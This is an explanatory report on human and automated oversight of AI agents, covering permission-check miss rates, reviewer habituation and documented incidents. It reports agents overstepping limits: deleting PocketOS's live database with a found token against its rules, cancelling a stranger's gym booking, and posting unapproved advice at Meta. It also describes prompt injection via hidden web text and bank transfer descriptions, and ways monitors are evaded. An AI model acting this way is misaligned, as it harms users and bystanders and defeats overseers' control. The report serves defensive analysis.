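The testers had none of their own work at stake, and programmers risking their own files might have read the prompts more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for an automated check to recognise. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps, although its data covers only Claude Code.

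Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic didn't assign users to one mode or the other, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step. The percentages also exclude sessions that the system never flagged.

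The 97% approval rate for single commands in Claude Code is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of plans, but perhaps simply because they want something designed differently. It is more telling that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a company should be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a sign of what its staff want.

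### From 7% missed to 81% missed

Outside tests of Anthropic's check have produced very different results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, added made-up attacks to records of real programming sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples it had studied. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude is likely to do on its own, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

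*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, found that the automated check missed 81% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine IT work, which led to 253 actions that changed something. About 37% of those actions fell outside what the check was designed to examine. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

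Ambiguous requests explain much of the rest. Suppose an employee asks the box company's agent to close old supplier accounts, meaning only the ones she manages. If the agent also closes a colleague's accounts, it breaks a rule she never stated. A check based only on her request is unlikely to flag those closures.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this explanation on three products with the same 128 requests. The checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had looked up. The researchers then added a statement of the missing rules to each request and had the checks judge the same actions again:

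| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ from the first results because the checks don't always give the same answer twice. Stronger checking models didn't solve the problem. In a repeat of the original test, Codex's usual checking model missed 77 of 84 actions, and a stronger one missed 82. Claude Code missed fewer actions with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give verdicts, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

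Stating the rules also changed the agents' behaviour, and none proposed an action that went too far in 384 new runs. However, the researchers took the rules from the test's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A manager writing rules for real work will probably forget some. Even with the rules stated, Codex's checker sometimes identified that the user had given little authority for an action but approved it anyway, usually because it predicted little damage.

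The 11% miss rate in Anthropic's study and the 81% in the independent test are therefore compatible. The check is good at detecting commands that would be dangerous almost anywhere, but it can't reliably detect when a command breaks a limit that nobody has stated. The person who made the request may know those limits, which is a good reason to ask them. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would do better on the same actions.

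### Reviewers outside programming

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned tasks.

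People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This group still approved 46% of the bad actions. Not all of these were unwelcome, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport unasked to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group still approved about 40% of the bad actions.

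A third group set its own rules in advance and blocked even less. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked.

Checking figures that an AI has extracted from a document is closer to accounts work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked such figures against tables from companies' emissions reports. Those who had to type the correct number whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the company may be encouraging approval without meaning to.

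In hiring and lending, people can disagree with an AI often and still fail to correct its bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

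Some companies have made careful review almost impossible. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100. One patient who kept appealing over a $350 blood test won when an outside doctor reviewed his file, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

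Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It later called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report*. The system was older than today's AI agents and used a fixed list. If the reporting is right, the process never gave the doctors the patient's file, so fatigue was not why they failed to examine claims.

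Better tools can help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for a ruling when the defendant hasn't responded. With the assistant, reviewers were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The cases contained few defects, so the study can't show precisely how many more the assistant helped people find. Displaying more information may not have the same effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read an agent's detailed record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences.

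### How approval becomes a habit

Reviewers' behaviour can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller.

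Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks each with a coding agent. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct, visibly failed the supplied tests, or contained a hidden error that the tests didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have exposed few of the missed errors.

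Seeing the agent fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. These are small numbers, and participants did about equally well overall before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, one correct task can be enough to make people less careful again.

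Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they can also check less when errors seem rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how one Claude model reviewed drafts written by AI. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and when 2% of the material was wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. In another experiment, the model looked up far fewer facts when the researchers told it the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%. Telling it to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified didn't help. A company that tells its checking model how reliable the agent has been could therefore make the check worse.

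### One real alarm in 46

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the check catches 89% of dangerous actions. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as Anthropic found in its own staff's sessions. The share of alarms that are real is:

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.89}{0.0001 \times 0.89 + 0.9999 \times 0.004} \approx 0.022$$

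If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of safe ones would catch 89 of them, miss 11 and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 46 would be real. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 18% of the alarms would be real, and at one in 100 it would be 69%. Nobody knows how often office agents take dangerous actions, and the 89% and 0.4% come from different tests, so this calculation is only an illustration.

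A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would get about 41 alarms a day, and usually at most one would be real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about an hour and a half for each real one, which is worth the time if it stops a large fraudulent payment. Keeping people alert is harder, because someone who has just dismissed dozens of false alarms has good reason to expect another.

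The company's choice of what happens after an alarm can therefore matter more than a few points of accuracy. The table applies the rates from Yan's second group and Anthropic's testers to a million actions, 100 of them dangerous:

| What the company does | Dangerous actions stopped | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks actions without asking anyone | 89 | None |
| The check alerts people, who refuse 54% of the dangerous actions | 48 | About 4,100 |
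| The check alerts people, who refuse 13.6% | 12 | About 4,100 |
| People approve every action without a check and refuse 13.6% | 14 | 1,000,000 |

The two middle rows may be too pessimistic, because people would probably take an alarm more seriously than an ordinary permission prompt, especially if it included the reason the action was flagged. But the rows show how a company could lose most of the benefit of a good check by letting inattentive staff overrule it.

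Claude Code avoids much of this because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue, so most false alarms don't need human review. An invoice agent often has no other way to pay a supplier, so its blocked payments would go to a clerk. If all 10,000 daily actions were payments, about 40 legitimate ones would be held each day, and the clerk would be under pressure to release them quickly. Attackers could try to exploit that pressure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

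## What has caused the harm so far

Most tests of reviewers and automated checks used planted commands or simulated work. Real incidents better show what goes wrong in companies, but only a few are well documented, and they involve different dangers. The documented incident that affected the most organisations was a theft of access tokens. In a large count of company cases, however, just over half involved no attacker. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks that use planted text, but the payment fraud against agents reported in July 2026 has no confirmed victim.

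Attackers also run AI agents of their own, which is a different problem from harm done through a company's own agents. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a data breach in which an attacker allegedly did this (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

The software company Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift held access tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep their customer records. Customers could also connect Drift to hundreds of other services, including Slack and Google Workspace.

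Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott. From 8 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

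The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. A Google analyst said in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that the number was so large because the attackers could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own platform. Each request carried a valid token, so it could look like normal Drift activity. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack says such attacks often go undetected because the attacker uses only access that someone has already granted (Krebs on Security, 2025).

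Salesloft announced a security problem on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, and worked with Salesforce to revoke Drift's tokens. In its notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention any theft. Google published the details on 26 August. Two days later it warned that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

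The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so many customers probably had records of the exports that they didn't read until Google told them to look.

The tokens still worked in August, more than five weeks after the attackers were last in the development platform. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped the attackers, because they also had refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Tying the tokens to a private key could have stopped them, unless they had stolen the key too. Customers could also have limited what Drift could read, since a tool for collecting sales leads probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases.

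It is debatable whether the Drift theft was an AI incident. Nobody misled Drift's language model, the model made no bad decision, and the same theft could have happened to an ordinary program with the same tokens. But companies that adopt agents create many more connections of this type, and each supplier that stores tokens for hundreds of customers is an attractive target.

### One employee's AI tool

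Attackers also got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through an outside AI tool. A Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to their work Google account. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai around February 2026.

According to Vercel (2026), the attackers used their access to Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys for other services. The customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, an option Vercel offers that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

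Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and told the affected customers, which it called a limited subset, to replace their keys. It searched its logs more widely, including records of who had read which variables, and found a small number of additional accounts. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. Its bulletin doesn't explain how the company first noticed the intrusion.

Two controls could have limited the damage. Vercel should have prevented the connection between one employee's AI tool and a company account from leading to customers' secrets. It should also have protected those secrets by default, so that customers didn't have to remember to protect each one. Vercel has since strengthened the default settings for the variables that store them.

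Vercel warns that the attack on Context.ai may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations, and advises administrators to check whether anyone in their company had connected it. Many administrators would not know without checking, because employees can often connect such tools without asking. Most companies in the surveys had discovered unknown agents, which suggests that some administrators would find connections they had not known about.

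Both thefts fit the view that the problem is access and identity. They also show a limit of least privilege, because Salesloft's customers and Vercel could apply it to their own agents but still depended on how well a supplier guarded its tokens.

### Malware behind n8n links

Attackers can also misuse an orchestration platform without stealing anything from it. Anyone can open a free n8n developer account, which comes with an address on n8n's own domain. A workflow at that address can return a web page to anyone who opens its link.

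Cisco Talos found criminals using such links from October 2025 to March 2026. Some of their emails looked like notices of a shared OneDrive folder. People who followed the link and opened the downloaded file installed an altered version of ordinary remote-management software, which gave the attackers lasting access to their computers. The file came from another server, but to the browser it appeared to come from n8n. Other senders used invisible images with n8n addresses to see who had opened an email.

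n8n worked for these senders as it does for any customer. Nobody broke into the platform, and the misuse didn't depend on an agent making a mistake. The people at risk were the email recipients, many of whom had probably never used n8n.

Talos measured a 686% rise in emails with n8n workflow links from January 2025 to March 2026, but the count includes harmless emails from companies that use n8n for ordinary business. Talos doesn't give the number of emails or the share that were malicious, so the figure can't be used as a growth rate for attacks. Talos also doesn't report how many people installed the software.

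Talos, part of Cisco, noticed the abuse by monitoring email and recommends Cisco's email filter as protection. It also sensibly advises companies to raise an alert when one of their computers contacts an automation platform that isn't part of an approved workflow, because blocking the whole platform would interrupt legitimate workflows. A company can only do this if it knows which workflows it has approved.

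### A $3 fee for an AI agent

The payment frauds reported in July 2026 targeted agents directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the network security vendor Zscaler, describes a website that posed as documentation for a programming tool. Hidden text told agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The site asked human visitors for the same payment. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten projects that led to similar sites.

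Zscaler tested whether agents would pay by building one that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 language models in a closed test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to recommend it as the genuine site. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. When Zscaler left out the real site, one model accepted the fake when given it with other sources, and another accepted it when given it alone.

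The websites were real, so criminals are evidently trying to steal from agents. But Zscaler documents no payment by a victim's agent. The cryptocurrency account on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler's claim that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" is therefore too strong.

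OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident tracker, reports "financial losses" and classifies the harm as having already happened. Zscaler had shown only an attempted theft and a laboratory test, so a researcher who relied on the tracker would wrongly count a successful theft.

The attempt still exposes a weakness in spending limits. If the box company's agent could buy software, it could pay the $3 fee 4,000 times, costing the company $12,000 without any payment coming near the $20,000 approval threshold. A rule that the agent may pay only suppliers already on file would stop the first payment.

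### Demonstrations without victims

Researchers' demonstrations are much easier to find than confirmed losses from planted text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. BodySnatcher and EchoLeak also count as demonstrations, since neither has a known victim.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe testing the assistant of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a €0.02 transfer with planted text in its description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. This was possible because the assistant could read descriptions written by strangers and didn't reliably treat them as data rather than as instructions. Vissers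 and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection for agents and was helping Bunq secure this one.

Company chatbots, like n8n, can give criminals a trusted address. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire got customer service chatbots to send phishing emails from companies' own addresses. He used a normal feature that sends customers a copy of their chat. Some chatbots hadn't properly checked who was asking. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in such chatbots, so companies evidently considered the problems real.

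A demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but not how often criminals use it. The lack of confirmed victims is partly good news, because researchers often report a flaw before anyone exploits it, but victims may also not have noticed. EchoLeak would have sent data out through an approved service, and a company might never connect such a leak with an email that arrived weeks earlier.

Criminals may also have easier options than planted text for now. A thief with Drift's tokens could copy a company's records without fooling a model. If companies protect their tokens better, planted text could become more attractive.

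### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to run their operations. In April 2026 a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, sets out what happened, based on a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane:

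1. The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided, without being asked, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. The token gave full authority over Railway's interface, including the power to delete volumes. It wasn't limited to the staging environment.
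4. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The live database and its volume-level backups disappeared within nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation may not be the real reason for the deletion, but it shows that the agent had access to the relevant rule and still broke it.

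PocketOS was almost certain to notice the deletion, because its customers depend on its service. Crane wrote that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us." Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect.

Security executives disagree about what kind of failure this was. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells access management, calls it an access control failure that the agent's autonomy made possible. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells threat detection, says the breakdown was in guardrails that the company could enforce, not in access control. Each explanation suits what the speaker's company sells, and both are partly right. The agent made a bad decision, and the token it used had enough access to make the result a disaster. With a token limited to staging, the same decision would have led to a failed command or the loss of some test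 data.

The agent's official permissions may have looked reasonable, because nobody had given it that token. A company that reviews only the access it has deliberately granted would miss the token, so it also has to look for credentials that an agent could find.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

An Australian technology professional's AI agent caused harm through a gym's booking system. He had asked the agent, which ran a Claude model on the OpenClaw platform, to book a class. The Australian cyber security organisation AusCERT (2026) reports that the agent found a way to reserve places earlier than the system was designed to allow. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up.

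The agent found that the booking system didn't check whether a user had the right to cancel another customer's reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the list, which moved the man from fourth to third. The agent then told him what it had done but couldn't put the other person back, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026).

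The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal in a way the user didn't intend. The man had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. ASD recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly when those actions could affect other people or outside services.

Giving the man's agent narrower permissions might not have helped, because he could reasonably let it manage his own bookings. The missing control was in the gym's system, which should have prevented one customer from cancelling another's place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) presents the case alongside AI companies' disclosures about their own agents.

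This agent belonged to a private individual, so the incident wasn't a failure of a company workflow, but it matters to companies because agents are becoming their customers. The box company might let suppliers correct their own invoices through a web portal. If the portal doesn't check whose invoice each supplier is changing, a supplier's agent could discover the flaw even if no human ever had. The person whose place the agent took might never have learned why they lost it without the agent's report.

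Agents that AI companies were testing have also reached external systems. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists five known cases in July and August involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Like OpenAI's July test, these cases and test runs don't give a failure rate for office agents.

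### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, engineers had access for about two hours to large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

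Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. It confirmed the incident and said the data didn't leak outside the company, as Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*.

The agent's only unapproved action was posting a message. A person then made the change that exposed the data. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), another AI-generated tracker entry, describes a "rogue" agent whose inaccurate advice and unapproved action led to the exposure. A reader could easily conclude from this that the agent exposed the data directly.

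Whatever checks Meta had did not stop the change to data access. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have helped, if the reviewer had spotted the mistake. A check on the change itself, whoever proposed it, would have been more dependable.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Individual cases can't show which cause is most common. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count cases for Cyera, which sells data security products, including controls for AI agents. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, security news, research and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, and people then reviewed the results. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies.

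In 188 of the 344 cases (55%), an AI system damaged a company's live systems and no attacker was involved. Halamish and Tokarev don't break down the other 156. Attackers may not have caused all of them, since some could be accidents that affected something other than live systems.

The published figures also don't add up. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, a total of 218 instead of 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the post doesn't say so. For the category of real-world damage, the text and the chart give different numbers:

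| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data or code | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the largest type despite these differences, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures, especially for financial harm, where one number is nearly twice the other.

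Some of the examples counted as company cases are also doubtful. They include robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers, and complaints from individual users on GitHub. One user reported that a coding agent had moved about 1,446 digital dollars between two of the user's own trading accounts. A customer service system at Sears exposed 3.7 million records, but the description suggests that people had misconfigured a database or interface, leaving it publicly accessible. Other examples fit better, such as an agent at AWS that deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

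Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting coding agents act unattended. That is plausible, but the number of agents and press interest in their failures were also growing quickly. Without knowing how many actions agents took, nobody can tell from these counts whether each agent became more dangerous.

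Almost all the deletions involved coding agents that could run commands or change code without confirmation. A single confirmation step might have prevented many of these losses. These cases are weaker evidence about accounts departments or recruitment than about programming, because agents there are more likely to pay the wrong amount or reject the wrong person than to erase a database.

### Deletions make news

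Cyera admits that its count almost certainly misses many failures that leave no trace. The effect could be large. Suppose agents cause 100 deletions, half of which become public, and 1,000 quiet errors in payments, 1% of which become public. Deletions would then make up most of the known cases:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.5 + 1{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 0.83$$

For unwatched decisions, public cases overstate the share of errors that are deletions, because a company notices a missing database at once, while a double payment may stay in the ledger for years. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, deletions would be 83% of public cases but only 9% of all errors.

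The cases reported since September 2026 mostly fit this pattern, and few concern company workflows. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about Claude Code. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. Cross mainly discusses William Baude, a law professor who asked Claude to renumber pages on 4 November and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. At PocketOS, by contrast, the deletion removed both the database and its volume-level backups.

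Banks have detected customers' personal agents inside bank accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The agents are using a legitimate interface in a way the banks didn't plan for, but their presence isn't evidence of a loss.

The autumn's most widely reported company case may not have involved an agent. In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* presented this as another case of an agent deleting something it shouldn't have, but also mentioned the broadcaster's denial. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed.

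The first headlines blamed AI for the loss of a Swedish reality TV series. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 was investigating a loss at its own supplier, so its finding isn't independent. But a count based on those headlines would include a case that the broadcaster says didn't involve AI. Counts can therefore include too many dramatic failures and too few quiet ones.

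### Counting cases or counting victims

Agents' own errors look like the largest problem if one counts reported cases rather than affected organisations, where stolen access ranks first. The Salesloft theft is a single incident, but it may have affected more than 700 organisations. Cyera's 188 cases would equal about 27% of that number if each had harmed one company.

Neither measure accounts for severity. One organisation might lose a list of business contacts, while another might lose its whole live database. Several of Cyera's cases also harmed more than one company. For example, PocketOS's customers depended on the data its agent deleted.

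Thefts are probably harder to notice than the errors that become public. Meta's exposure lasted about two hours, and the gym agent reported its own action. Salesloft took at least 12 days to announce a problem, and the attackers' requests carried valid tokens during that time. According to Trend Micro, about two months passed between the infection at Context.ai and Vercel's disclosure. Stolen access may therefore be more common than public reports suggest, though the same is true of agents' unnoticed mistakes.

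For a company deciding what to fix first, whether an attacker or an error caused the harm matters less than it seems. An attacker used Drift's tokens, which could export whole collections of records. At PocketOS, a mistaken agent working on a staging task used a token that could delete live data. Narrower access would have reduced the harm in both cases. Narrowing the agent's access would have done much less at Meta, where the agent only gave advice and an employee with the necessary access acted on it.

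## What oversight of an agent workflow would require

The box company can keep its invoice agent and still let people see, limit and undo its decisions. In the original workflow, a supplier's email led to a $12,400 payment that nobody looked at. The rebuilt workflow handles 40 invoices a day, and its figures are hypothetical.

Supporters of every view would accept much of the design, including narrow permissions, bank details that come only from the company's own records, and a log the agent can't alter. They disagree about how much the agent may pay on its own and whether a person or a program should check it, so the company has to decide both.

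### A register with owners and end dates

The company starts by listing its agents. Each entry names an accountable owner and a deputy, and gives the agent's purpose, accounts, triggers, tools, model version and end date. If nobody renews an agent by its end date, its credentials stop working, so a forgotten agent fails within months instead of running for years. ASD's ACSC recommends similar expiry timers when one agent delegates authority to another.

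The register will be incomplete, so somebody has to search for unregistered agents. They can check the applications that employees have connected to their work accounts, the access tokens that the company's main systems have issued, bills from model providers, and network traffic to orchestration platforms. A bill may reveal an agent that a clerk pays for with a company card, but an agent on a free account may show up only in the network traffic.

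The company could give owners of unregistered agents two weeks to register them, because shutting down every such agent at once would stop useful work and encourage staff to hide the next one. This grace period would not apply to agents that can move money or send data outside the company.

### Sorting the agent's actions

Next the company lists what the invoice agent can do, how much each action could cost and whether anyone could undo it.

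| Action | Largest loss | Can the company undo it? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, contract or goods receipt | None by itself | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Draft a payment | None until release | Yes | Runs freely |
| Pay up to $5,000 to an account on file | $5,000 | Until release | Runtime check, then a hold |
| Pay more than $5,000, or a price that differs from the contract | The whole invoice | Until release | Runtime check, a person, then a hold |
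| Email a supplier | Confidential data | No | A person |
| Change bank details or a contract price | Every later payment | Only for payments not yet released | The agent has no permission |

The $12,400 invoice now waits for a supervisor.

Some users of automated checks already review certain actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an account of three customers published by Anthropic, describes a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health who lets an automated check approve most of a programming agent's actions, but not Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Gusto, another technology company, verifies each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

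The box company also needs to avoid passing the supplier's text to the payment agent as instructions. It could use only part of CaMeL to do this, because the full system would leave more invoices for clerks.

An automated check is a better choice than human approval for the company's payments up to $5,000. A fixed rule can compare the payee, order and goods receipt every time, and people approve too many bad actions when they see a long series of prompts. An automated check would be the wrong choice for rejecting job applicants, because a rule can't judge a career gap and the applicant may have a legal right to human intervention.

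### Who decides when to ask a person

ASD's ACSC advises that the people who design or run the system should decide when human approval is needed, and never leave that decision to the agent. Some working systems let a model make part of this decision.

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes an oversight system on a live platform that chain businesses use to manage their branches. A model sorts each task into one of three tiers, using a risk score based on the type of operation, the number of records affected, whether it crosses brands or locations, and how often similar tasks failed in the past 30 days. Tasks in the light tier go straight to a gateway that checks permissions. In the standard tier, a second model reviews the plan first. In the full tier, another model also checks the result and can start a repair. The gateway holds riskier calls until a person confirms them, even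 if the system restarts.

They tested the design on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks:

| Arrangement | Risky actions that ran without review | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with no controls | 12.8% | 18.5 seconds | $0.042 |
| Full review of every task | 0.6% | 42.1 seconds | $0.098 |
| Three tiers | 0.5% | 22.4 seconds | $0.041 |

About 55% of tasks took the light route, 30% the standard one and 15% the full one. Without the second model's review, the unreviewed share rose from 0.5% to 6.3%. This is useful evidence from real work, but Pan and Hou tested their own system and measured whether risky actions received a review, not whether they did harm.

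The model put about 3.4% of tasks in the wrong tier at first. At that rate, the box company would have more than one invoice a day in the wrong tier. Unreviewed risky actions were most common in the light tier, at 1.2%.

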